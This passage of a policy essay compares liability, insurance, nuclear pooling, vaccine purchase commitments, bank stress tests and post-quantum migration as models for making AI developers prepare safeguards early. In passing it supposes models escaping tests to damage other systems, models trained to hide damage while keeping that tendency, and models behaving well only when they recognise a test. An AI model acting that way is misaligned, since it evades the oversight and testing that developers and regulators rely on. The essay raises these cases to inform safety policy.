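Weil, a law professor, proposes a way around this limit in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Courts can't collect enough money after a catastrophe, so they would charge companies for the risk earlier, by awarding punitive damages (payments on top of the victim's own losses) in smaller cases that reveal the same danger.

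In the example above, the company ignores $900 million of the expected cost. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the model will cause a smaller accident for the same underlying reason, such as escaping from a test and damaging another company's systems. If the court would then award $9 billion in punitive damages, the company's expected cost rises by $900 million (0.1 × $9 billion), which brings the original $100 million up to the full $1 billion. The company can afford the award, and the prospect of paying it is a reason to build the $300 million safeguard before any accident happens.

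The size of the award would also depend on how closely the two risks are connected. Better containment might prevent both the small escape and a much worse one, so a court could add a large sum. If a chatbot gave someone bad tax advice, correcting the mistake would probably not reduce catastrophic risk, so the court should add nothing.

A company could try to prevent the smaller accidents without reducing the larger danger, for example by training a model to avoid conspicuous damage while leaving its tendency to escape unchanged. Weil acknowledges this problem in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and wants the formula to give heavy weight to how much the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. That is the right principle, but to apply it, a court would need a good understanding of why the model misbehaved.

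American constitutional law is a serious obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. If the victim in the example lost $10 million, that guideline would allow $90 million, or 1% of the calculated amount. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case, but Weil's damages would cover a danger to the whole public. A legislature could perhaps set the formula in advance and treat the payment as a charge for risk, but the courts might still reject it.

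Estimating the risk would be just as hard. If one expert put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 0.01%, their estimates of the appropriate award would differ by roughly a factor of ten. METR and Anthropic couldn't fully agree on whether AI progress at the company had doubled in speed, which is much easier to estimate. A catastrophe might also happen without a smaller accident first, or before the courts had finished dealing with one.

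For reasons like these, some scholars give liability a smaller role. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024) replies to them in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the central problem, which is that developers create risks for other people. He would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous, according to Harvard College (2026).

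### How insurers could price preparation

An insurer that has to pay for a developer's accidents has a reason to check how well prepared the developer is. Suppose it sells the developer $5 billion of cover for a year and estimates the chance of a full claim at 2%, or 1% if the developer installs better monitoring. Before overheads and profit, the monitoring cuts the premium from $100 million to $50 million, so if it costs $30 million, the developer saves $20 million overall. The insurer could also make the monitoring a condition of cover and inspect it.

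Liability insurance mainly rewards safeguards for current models, because policies usually last a year. To reward readiness, an insurer might sell a three-year policy that covered more capable models only if the developer had finished certain safeguards first. A developer that fell behind would have to delay its next model or operate it uninsured.

Miles Brundage's *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* lists lower insurance premiums as one of several possible rewards for meeting a higher safety standard, but Brundage doubts that cyber insurance has been a great success. Compared with cyber incidents, insurers know even less about catastrophic AI accidents, which have no claims history.

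So far, many insurers have focused on excluding AI from their cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the analytics company Verisk, writes standard policies that much of the industry uses. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability insurance. According to the law firm Fenwick, the main exclusion removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI. The definition of generative AI, given in Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, is broad enough to include any system that learns from data and can produce text or code.

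Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) adds that the insurer Berkley introduced its own "absolute" AI exclusion, though cyber or property policies may still cover some losses. By July, insurers were filing more of these exclusions with regulators. Nobody yet knew how widely insurers would use them. However, one expert quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) expected rapid adoption in most types of cover.

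An exclusion applies equally to well-prepared and careless companies. But it leaves them responsible for their own losses, which is better for safety than cheap insurance sold without regard to risk. Exclusions can also come before more useful policies. Fenwick points out that insurers first excluded cyberattacks from ordinary policies and later sold separate cover for them. A lawyer quoted in *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* thinks the ISO forms will help insurers define and price AI risk.

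A few insurers are already trying to price AI risk. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup launched in July 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard. This is close to a design that would reward preparation, but it is aimed at ordinary business losses, such as an agent leaking data, and no private insurer could pay for a $1 trillion disaster.

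### Pooled liability for nuclear accidents

The American nuclear industry faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when no insurer would cover the worst possible reactor accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now provides two layers of compensation. The operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance for the site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country pays up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in annual instalments. With around 95 reactors, the two layers total roughly $16 billion. Congress decides what to do about any damage above that.

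The second layer gives each operator a financial interest in how well the others run their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates plants. The pool charges good and bad operators the same, but the industry's mutual insurer considers these ratings when it sets premiums, so a well-run plant pays less for that insurance.

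Critics of the act mainly object that it limits what the industry has to pay. The Japanese government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than ¥23 trillion, or around $150 billion. That is over nine times the American pool, although it includes the cost of dismantling the plant. The cap is in effect a public subsidy, and it weakens each operator's incentive to prevent the worst accidents.

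If the six companies that signed the White House Accord formed a pool, each would have to contribute about $17 billion for it to reach $100 billion. Each company would then have a strong reason to want the others to have better safeguards, which could ease the pressure to cut corners. But AI developers compete much more directly than electricity companies do and would be reluctant to let rivals inspect their work. They would probably also ask for a cap on their liability in return for joining.

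### Paying for a plant's closure in advance

Price-Anderson's second layer is a promise to pay after an accident, but American operators must set money aside in advance for dismantling a reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets a minimum amount by formula. Most operators build up the money over the plant's life in a trust outside their control, so it should still be there if the company fails. They report the balance every two years, or every year when closure is near, and must make up any shortfall.

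An AI developer could pay into a similar trust for the safeguards it will need at its next capability threshold. The payments would cost the company money immediately, unlike a goal and target date posted on a website. If the developer got the money back once an independent assessor confirmed that the safeguards worked, it would also have a reason to finish them early.

But a nuclear operator knows roughly what it will have to do and when. Even so, a plant can close before enough money has been saved. When Vermont Yankee shut in 2014, its decommissioning fund held about half of the estimated $1.2 billion cost, and the owner originally planned to wait decades for investment returns to cover the rest. A new owner began dismantling the plant much sooner than that.

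An AI developer could not take decades to build up a fund. Suppose it saves $1 billion a year for a $3 billion safeguard that it expects to need in three years. If the capability that requires the safeguard arrives after 18 months, the fund will hold only half the money. The regulator could require larger payments at the start, or tie payments to measured capability instead of the calendar. If nobody knows how to build the safeguard, any estimate of its cost would be little more than a guess.

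### The advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines

A government can also promise to buy a safeguard that does not exist yet. The best-known model is an advance market commitment, in which donors guarantee to pay for a product if someone makes one that meets a standard set in advance.

In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. The scheme began in 2009. The vaccine had to cover the strains responsible for most serious disease in the target regions, and buyers could pay only for doses that countries had requested. Manufacturers promised to supply doses for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. In return, they received an extra $3.50 for each of roughly the first fifth of those doses.

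Each manufacturer's share of the fund depended on how many doses it promised to supply each year. The target was 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million could receive 15% of the money, or $225 million. This encouraged companies to build factories before poor countries had placed orders.

Pfizer and GSK began supplying vaccines in 2010. By the time the scheme ended in 2020, it had helped immunise more than 150 million children and, by one estimate, prevented about 700,000 deaths. Michael Kremer, an economist who helped develop the idea, and two colleagues found that coverage in poor countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than coverage of rotavirus vaccines did, which had no such scheme. The vaccines also differed in other ways, so nobody can be sure how much of the success was due to the commitment.

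Critics, including Médecins Sans Frontières, argued that the scheme paid two large companies too much. No other manufacturer qualified for nearly a decade, until the Serum Institute of India entered at about $2 a dose. The scheme mostly paid for production, and it gives little evidence that such promises lead to new inventions, because an earlier pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and the newer ones were already in late development.

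### Which safety results could a government buy?

To use this method for AI safety, a buyer would have to define a useful result precisely enough that companies would trust the promise and couldn't collect the money for something useless. The specifications below are invented.

| Result | Possible specification | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper monitoring | Catches 95% of hidden test attacks while using at most 2% as much computing power as the work it monitors | Real attacks may be harder to spot |
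| Resistance to jailbreaks | Survives 60 days of paid attacks while refusing fewer than one in 1,000 harmless requests | Future attackers will be better |
| Proof of which model produced an output | Detects altered model weights 99% of the time and slows the model by less than 1% | Covers only one kind of attack |
| Alignment of AI that surpasses human experts | No adequate test exists | A model may behave well only when it recognises a test |

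Monitoring is probably the best place to start. A system that met this specification would need about a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI's system uses. That would make it valuable to every developer, and a buyer could measure the saving directly. Verification is also promising because Anthropic already has a prototype. Like the pneumococcal vaccines, both need someone to turn early versions into something many organisations can use.

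Alignment is a poor candidate for funding that requires the buyer to describe the answer in advance. Researchers can deliberately build misaligned models and pay for methods that detect them, but those methods may miss misalignment that arises in another way. Ordinary research grants make more sense here because they don't require such a description.

The vaccine scheme paid for doses delivered, and an AI safety buyer could also pay for use. It might pay 20% when a monitoring system passed its test and the rest as developers installed it on their most capable models. The buyer could update the attacks used in the test before each payment, within limits agreed at the start. The inventor would then have a reason to keep improving the system as models advanced, but would also demand a higher price because the system might fail a later test.

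## Bank stress tests and resolution plans

Since 2009, the US Federal Reserve has tested how well large banks would cope with a hypothetical severe recession. A bank that does worse must rely more on its shareholders' money, which is usually its most expensive kind of funding. This resembles an insurance premium that rises with risk, except that a regulator sets the price.

American regulators also make the largest banks plan for their own failure, and in 2016 they restricted the growth of one whose plan was too weak. No AI regulator appears to do either yet.

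### How the stress test sets a price

The test measures capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders. Shareholders absorb losses first, so a bank with more capital can lose more before it fails. Regulators express capital as a ratio, which is roughly the bank's capital divided by its assets, with riskier assets counting for more.

Michael Barr, now a Federal Reserve governor, worked at the Treasury in early 2009 and described how the tests began in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). Investors didn't know which banks could survive the financial crisis, so regulators tested 19 large institutions against a deeper recession than forecasters expected. They found that 10 needed more capital, $75 billion in total, and gave them six months to raise it. Nine raised it privately.

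The current test has four steps.

1. **Scenario.** The Federal Reserve writes a hypothetical recession. In the 2026 version, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30% and share prices fall by 58%.
2. **Data.** Each bank reports its finances and the risks it has taken, mostly through its regular regulatory filings.
3. **Projection.** The Federal Reserve's own models estimate the bank's losses and income over nine quarters, and the lowest point its capital ratio would reach.
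4. **Buffer.** The Federal Reserve sets a stress capital buffer, which the bank must hold on top of a 4.5% minimum. The buffer equals the projected fall in the capital ratio plus a year's planned dividends, and is never less than 2.5%.

Suppose two banks each have a capital ratio of 12%, $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, and planned dividends worth 0.4% of those assets. Bank A has lent heavily on credit cards, and its ratio falls to 8.5% in the hypothetical recession. Bank B has safer loans, and its ratio falls to 9.5%.

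| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ratio before the recession | 12% | 12% |
| Lowest ratio in the recession | 8.5% | 9.5% |
| Projected fall | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |
| A year's planned dividends | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Stress capital buffer | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Minimum plus buffer | 8.4% | 7.4% |

Bank B needs one percentage point less capital, or $5 billion, which it can lend or return to its shareholders. The requirement based on the test can't fall below 2.5%, so a bank whose capital ratio would barely fall in the test can't lower its requirement further by becoming safer. This example leaves out the additional capital surcharge on the very largest banks.

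A bank that uses part of its buffer can keep operating, but the rules limit how much of its recent profit it can pay out in dividends, share buybacks and certain bonuses. The limit starts at 60% and falls to 40%, 20% and then zero as the buffer shrinks. If Bank A's actual ratio fell to 7%, it would have 2.5 points of its 3.9-point buffer left and could pay out at most 40% of that profit.

The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test* gives current capital buffers ranging from 2.5% to 11.5%. In the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2026) projected that 32 banks would have losses of nearly $708 billion and that their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2%. Capital One's projected ratio fell by 3.3 percentage points, mainly because of its credit card loans.

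### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The buffer is worth billions of dollars to a large bank, so banks have a strong interest in how the Federal Reserve calculates it. Their trade associations sued in December 2024, arguing that the Federal Reserve should publish its models and scenarios for comment before using them. The Federal Reserve proposed similar changes in 2025, and in February 2026 it froze existing buffers until 2027 while it considered public comments.

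The 2026 test therefore had no effect on capital requirements. *DFAST 2026*, an analysis of the results, found that the freeze denied a lower buffer to 16 banks that had done better. Barr dissented, objecting in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026) that the decision kept requirements at "outdated levels" when the Federal Reserve could have based them on banks' latest risks.

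The Federal Reserve finalised the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will invite comments on its scenarios and major model changes every year. From 2028, it will also average each bank's last two results, according to 鲍's Chinese-language report, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. The Federal Reserve expects this to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

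Averaging delays the reward for improvement. If Bank A reduced its projected fall from 3.5 points to 2.5, a buffer based on one test would drop by a full point. Under averaging, it would drop by half a point after the first test, and by the other half only if the bank did equally well in the next one. A bank that becomes riskier also gets an extra year before its buffer rises by the full amount. Sixteen of the 22 banks tested in both 2025 and 2026 would have had worse scores under averaging, according to *DFAST averaging reform would hit 75% of tested banks*.

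The banks have a reasonable complaint. If a regulator sets a requirement worth billions using a model that outsiders can't fully examine, the regulator may make mistakes that the bank can't find or challenge. Banking groups also argue that more stable requirements help banks plan their capital.

Barr, who cast the only vote against the final rules, thinks the Federal Reserve already discloses a lot, and he compares full disclosure to handing out the exam questions in advance. Senator Elizabeth Warren, quoted by Banking Dive, similarly said that "certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide." Barr also expects banks to object to the parts of a model that overstate their risks and keep quiet about the parts that understate them, so each round of comments would weaken the test a little.

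Barr would separate the tests from capital requirements. The Federal Reserve would set buffers by general rules, high enough to keep total capital the same. It could then change its scenarios freely and use several at once. This would probably make the tests more informative, but it would remove most of the automatic reward for a bank that performs well. Barr accepts that requirements would fit individual banks less closely. Supervisors at the European Central Bank, by contrast, want test results to feed more directly into capital requirements, according to *ECB bank supervisors want top-down stress test that bites*.

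### Plans for failing without a rescue

A bank can still fail after passing every test. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American legislative response to the financial crisis, therefore requires large financial companies to write resolution plans, or living wills. A company must show how it could go through bankruptcy quickly and in an orderly way, without a government rescue. It has to work out which parts it would sell or close, where it would find cash, and how it would keep essential services running.

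The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) judge the plans together. In April 2016 they rejected the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. They told each bank exactly what was wrong with its plan and gave it until 1 October to fix it. A bank that failed again risked stricter requirements or limits on its growth, as ABF Journal reported.

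Four of the five banks fixed their plans, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016). Wells Fargo fixed one of its three deficiencies but still hadn't shown how it would simplify its legal structure or keep shared services running during a failure. American Banker's *Wells Flunks Second Living Wills Test; Growth Restricted* reported that regulators found little more on legal structure than a few sentences of "aspirational guidance". Many of the safety frameworks that AI companies now publish could attract the same criticism.

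In December 2016 the regulators banned Wells Fargo from setting up international banking entities or buying non-bank companies. HousingWire reported that it had until 31 March 2017 to submit another revision and would face further limits if that failed too. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, regulators could eventually have ordered it to sell parts of its business. The bank submitted a better plan, and the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies* (2017) announced the end of the restrictions that April. They had lasted just over four months. Its next full plan had no deficiencies, according to Wells Fargo (2017). (The better-known cap on the bank's total assets, imposed in 2018, followed a scandal over fake customer accounts.)

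This episode is encouraging because the penalty grew more severe the longer the bank took, and ended once the bank had done the work. Existing customers were largely unaffected. But regulators were judging a written plan that Wells Fargo never had to use, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

### Whether tested banks became safer

Large American banks have more than doubled their capital ratios since the financial crisis, from about 5% to 12% or more. Barr partly credits the stress tests, which seems right, although international rules also raised capital requirements over the same period. Banks also held up well in the 2020 recession, when unemployment briefly passed 14%, but the government was supporting households and businesses on an enormous scale.

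Comparisons between tested and untested banks are more useful. *Lending Implications of U.S. Bank Stress Tests* (Acharya, Berger and Roman, 2018) found that tested banks cut their lending, particularly to riskier borrowers. *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending* (Cortés and colleagues, 2020) found that the banks most affected by the tests moved credit from riskier areas to safer ones. Total lending to small businesses did not fall, apparently because smaller banks filled the gap. The tested banks probably became safer, but some of the risk moved to untested banks.

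Preparing for a stress test may also help a bank, because working through a severe scenario can reveal weaknesses that its everyday risk management misses, as American Action Forum's *The Evolution of Bank Stress Testing* argues.

Banks have also learned to improve their scores without becoming much safer. In the late 2010s, some bought short-term financial contracts that would pay out in a recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, yet they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, they would have been far too expensive to renew. Supervisors eventually dealt with the problem. *An Examination of Bank Behavior Around Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Cornett et al., 2020) found that tested banks raised their capital ratios more than other banks did in the quarter when a test began, then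 let them fall again.

Before 2008, a separate regulator ran stress tests on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that guarantee a large share of American mortgages. The tests became formulaic and missed the growing danger in the housing market. Both companies passed, then needed about $190 billion of public money.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

Two large banks, Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse, collapsed within ten days of each other in March 2023. Neither case is good evidence of how well the American system works, because its main stress test had not yet covered Silicon Valley Bank and covered only part of Credit Suisse.

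| | Silicon Valley Bank | Credit Suisse |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve stress test | None; the first was due in 2024 | American subsidiary only, which passed in 2022 |
| Resolution plan | Holding company exempt; the bank filed its first plan in December 2022 | Plans in Switzerland and the United States |
| Capital ratio at the end of 2022 | About 12% | About 14% |
| Main causes | Bond losses as interest rates rose, then a run | Years of scandals and losses, then a run |
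| Official response | Guarantee of all deposits | Takeover by UBS, with state support |

Silicon Valley Bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Congress and the Federal Reserve had loosened the rules for banks of its size, and a long transition period let it pass $100 billion in assets years before its first stress test. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. By the end of 2022, the bonds it intended to hold to maturity had lost about $15 billion, almost as much as its total equity. Its capital ratio still looked healthy because the rules didn't count those losses. Most of its deposits were too large for insurance to cover fully, and on 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion.

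An earlier test would probably not have caught the problem. The recession scenario for 2022 assumed low interest rates, which would have made the bank's bonds look safer. The scenarios for 2025 and 2026 also assume falling rates. The Federal Reserve has explored other dangers, including stagflation (high inflation in a weak economy), but this separate analysis doesn't affect capital requirements (Federal Reserve, 2024). The main test also measures losses, so it gives little warning of how quickly depositors might withdraw their money.

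According to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, the bank's own model showed in 2022 that the bank was breaching its limits on interest-rate risk. The bank responded by changing an assumption about how long depositors would stay, which removed the breach from the model's results without reducing the risk.

The Credit Suisse case is more troubling for living wills. Swiss regulators had spent years preparing a plan to convert some of the bank's debt into capital so that it could continue without a rescue. An international review later judged that regulators could have carried out the plan, but the Swiss government feared that using it might set off a wider financial crisis. The government instead arranged a takeover by UBS, guaranteeing up to 9 billion Swiss francs of losses and providing large emergency loans. Customers had withdrawn more than 100 billion francs in the last quarter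 of 2022, even though the bank had a capital ratio of 14%.

Zhang (2026) notes that banks, lawyers and regulators had spent countless hours on living wills and on the government's powers to wind up large institutions, yet nobody seemed to bother with either in the American banking panic of March 2023. This is a serious objection to living wills, though Silicon Valley Bank's holding company was too small to need one. *Reappraising Dodd-Frank's Living Will Regime* (Suska, 2017) defended the plans as a pragmatic reform. They may still be worthwhile if writing them makes banks simpler and easier to sell. But officials in a panic will choose whatever looks safest at the time, and a bank that expects this has less reason to take its plan seriously.

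### Proposals for AI developers

No published proposal appears to set out a full stress test of a frontier developer's readiness for future capabilities. Existing proposals use parts of the idea.

*Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, from a Microsoft project that covered eight fields, includes a study of bank stress tests by Kathryn Judge. Judge argues that the 2009 test was credible largely because Congress had already provided $700 billion, which the Treasury could use to support any bank that couldn't raise enough capital privately. Without such a backstop, regulators hesitate to run a public test that might reveal bad news. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty. If it found that every leading developer was unprepared for a capability six months away, it would need the power to delay the models or the means to help finish the safeguards. Otherwise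 it would be tempted to set an easier test.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a case for regulating large AI developers as companies, rather than regulating particular models or uses. Bank stress tests and resolution plans already apply to whole companies. A readiness test for AI developers would have to do the same, because a company's staffing, security and plans matter before a dangerous model exists.

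New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act* proposes something closer to a resolution regime. It would designate major AI and computing providers as "Systemically Important Technology Institutions". If one failed, the government would turn it into a public research utility, paid for by levies on the industry, to keep essential services running and prevent a fire sale of valuable technology to foreign adversaries. The proposal addresses financial collapse, but a very profitable company could still be unprepared to withdraw a dangerous model.

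A living will for AI safety would need to cover that case too. The developer might have to show how it would shut down a widely used model within a day, which hospitals or power companies would need a replacement, and who would guard the model weights and keep monitoring systems running if the company went bankrupt. Unlike with most bank plans, the company could rehearse parts of this one by switching selected customers to an older model and seeing what broke.

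The AI stress tests proposed in Britain would examine financial firms that use AI. QA Financial's *Standard Chartered legal head flags urgent push for AI stress testing* describes MPs' concern that many firms could use similar models and make a market panic worse. Regulators would learn little about AI developers from such tests.

### What an AI regulator could copy

The common scenario is probably the most useful part of bank stress tests to copy. Under the EU code, each developer defines its own risk tiers, which makes forecasts hard to compare. A regulator could instead tell every developer to assume that in six months it will have a model able to attack well-defended computer systems without human help, and that a thief has stolen an employee's password. Each company would list the safeguards it needed and when they would be ready. If one company needed four months and another needed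 ten, the second company's safeguards would be ready four months after its model. The regulator would have to check those estimates itself, as the Federal Reserve does by running its own models.

It should also vary the scenario and keep some details secret. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) warns that too much disclosure encourages banks to behave strategically, and recommends making more use of reverse stress tests, which start from a failure and work backwards to what could have caused it. For example, a developer could start from the theft of its best model and work out which defences would have had to fail.

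Graded consequences would transfer fairly well to AI. A regulator could limit how much computing power the second company used for frontier research until it closed most of its gap, and block the dangerous model only if the gap remained. A small shortfall would bring a small penalty, so the regulator might be more willing to report it. Resubmission would work too, as it did with Wells Fargo. The regulator would name the deficiency, set a deadline, and lift the restriction once the company had fixed it.

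Banks have decades of records on how many borrowers default when unemployment rises, yet the Federal Reserve's scenarios still missed the risk that caused Silicon Valley Bank to fail. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so an AI regulator would rely much more on judgement, and companies would have stronger grounds to challenge its scores in court.

AI safety also has no common unit like capital. A dollar of capital absorbs a dollar of loss from mortgages, credit cards or bad trades, so the Federal Reserve can add the losses together and set one requirement. But a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons doesn't stop anyone from stealing model weights. A regulator would therefore need a separate result for each danger, and shouldn't let a good result on one offset a bad result on another. A bank that falls short can also sell shares within six months, while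 an AI developer may need a safeguard that hasn't been invented yet.

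## Replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it

Bank regulators know roughly what they are testing for because recessions happen regularly. Governments have also ordered preparation for a quantum computer large enough to break the encryption that protects most internet traffic, although no such machine has ever existed. That plan faced a different test in late 2026, when AI developers reported weaknesses in current encryption that can apparently be exploited without a quantum computer.

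### What a quantum computer would break

Public-key encryption lets two computers communicate privately even if they have never shared a secret. Each has a public key, which anyone can see, and a matching private key. Its security depends on a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, a widely used method, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Multiplying the primes takes a fraction of a second, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from a 2,048-bit product in a useful amount of time. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different hard problem and uses much shorter keys, often 256 bits.

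In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. An attacker with such a machine could work out a private key from the public one, then read messages or forge digital signatures. Computers use these signatures to check that a website or software update is genuine. Existing quantum computers are far too small and make too many errors to do this.

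A forger has to wait for a quantum computer, but a spy can copy encrypted data now and store it until a quantum computer can decrypt it. The Hacker News (2026) explains that this strategy, known as "harvest now, decrypt later", is why the deadlines matter today. If someone copies a list of undercover agents in 2026 and decrypts it in 2036, the agents may still be in danger.

### Mosca's inequality

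Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, devised a simple test of whether an organisation has left it too late to prepare. It is too late if

x + y > z

where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years it will take to replace the encryption, and z is the number of years until the machine exists.

Suppose that an organisation's data must stay secret for 10 years (x), replacing its encryption will take 8 years (y), and quantum computers will be able to break the old encryption in 15 years (z). Then x + y is 18, so the organisation is three years late. Some data sent with the old encryption near the end of year 8 must stay secret until year 18, but an attacker could read it from year 15. To be on time, the organisation should have started three years ago, or it must finish in five years instead of eight.

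For most digital signatures, x is zero because an attacker gains nothing by storing them. The same organisation would replace its signatures seven years before the machine arrived. But it has to replace every one. Valsorda (2026) points out in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that a system remains open to forgery as long as it trusts even one vulnerable key.

For many AI safeguards, x is also zero. A misuse filter only has to be working when the dangerous model arrives, so a developer is too late only if the lead time is longer than the time to the threshold. The hypothetical developer in the EU example needed six months to install its safeguards and expected to reach the next tier in seven, so it would be ready a month early.

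Protection against theft is different, because a thief can keep a copy of today's model and later use better methods to give it dangerous abilities. If the developer's model weights had to stay secret for a year, x + y would be 18 months and z would be 7 months, so the developer would already be 11 months late.

Unlike defenders of encryption, an AI developer can increase z by delaying its own model, though it can't delay a rival's. In both fields z is only a forecast, and forecasting when AI capabilities will arrive is difficult.

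### How governments encouraged preparation

The American standards agency, NIST, began by opening a public competition for replacements in 2016. It published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. The two most important are ML-KEM, which computers use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which they use for signatures. Both rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Organisations could then plan ordinary engineering work instead of waiting for an invention, but choosing the standards had taken eight years.

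The next step was to take inventory, and since 2022 American law has required federal agencies to list the vulnerable encryption they use. This takes work because encryption is hidden in software libraries, payment terminals and industrial equipment that nobody has examined for years. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order signed on 22 June, also requires each agency to name one person to lead its migration. Officials must publish the minimum contents of a "cryptographic bill of materials", a list that would let software automatically check which encryption methods a product uses.

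Purchasing rules give suppliers a financial reason to finish early. From 1 January 2027, new equipment for American national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Suppliers that miss the date will lose contracts to those that meet it. The June order also told officials to propose a rule requiring certain federal contractors to meet the new standards by the end of 2030.

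The last incentive is a deadline for replacing the old methods. In a 2024 draft, NIST proposed discouraging the most common key sizes after 2030 and disallowing all vulnerable public-key methods after 2035. The main American, British and European dates are now as follows.

| Where | What organisations should do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | Buy only quantum-resistant products | From 1 January 2027 |
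| Most important US federal systems | Replace the methods used to agree on keys | 31 December 2030 |
| Most important US federal systems | Replace digital signatures | 31 December 2031 |
| UK | Find vulnerable systems and write a first plan | 2028 |
| UK | Finish the highest-priority work | 1 January 2031 |
| UK | Finish everything | 2035 |
| EU | Begin national transitions | End of 2026 |
| EU | Protect high-risk uses | End of 2030 |
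| EU | Protect medium-risk uses where feasible | End of 2035 |

The June order brought the federal dates forward from 2035 only for the most important systems, and it sets no penalty for agencies that miss them. The British and European timetables are mostly guidance. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called for urgent action in December 2026 without moving its 2031 date.

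In 2024 the White House estimated that the federal migration would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, excluding national security systems. By late October 2025, more than half of the human web traffic through Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, used post-quantum key agreement. Adoption was fairly quick because a few browser makers and hosting companies could switch it on for everyone. Post-quantum signatures are much further behind, and Google does not expect Chrome to support a new type of post-quantum website certificate until early 2027.

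### Factoring records set with AI agents

From February 2020 until September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had 829 bits. Eric Lu factored the 862-bit RSA-260 on 3 September, as recorded in *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026). *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), published on 19 September, gives the factors of an 896-bit number. Both used AI coding agents, Lu with Cognition's Devin and Weis with Anthropic's Claude.

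The agents adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) puts the work for RSA-896 at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work one GPU would do in 30 years. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that a 2,048-bit key would take about 35 billion times as much work with the same method, or roughly a trillion GPU-years. In November, Google DeepMind's agents also found cheaper ways to attack old 1,024-bit keys, but 2,048-bit keys remained secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

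These records came from better engineering, so they posed little danger to modern keys. They are more worrying as evidence that progress is hard to forecast, since anyone extrapolating from the previous six years would not have expected the record to be broken twice in 16 days.

### The weaknesses reported in December 2026

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods, and referred to recent discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. In a joint statement with two other agencies, it said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda, a cryptographer, thinks this wording could mean that an attack is barely practical, so only a few organisations could afford it.

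Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in their own joint statement that each company's tests of unreleased models had independently turned up flaws in certain encryption methods used online. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there long before AI found them. The companies said the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, but they did not name the methods at risk or publish the attacks.

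The companies' tests gave defenders some warning before the public had models with the same ability. But another developer or a foreign government could find the same weaknesses. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a report that the NSA had wanted the companies to pause this research and confine further work to a small team. By 8 December, the agency was insisting that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That seems right for a flaw that already exists in everyone's software, but such a flaw is also a reason to restrict who can see the results.

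### Which methods are probably weaker

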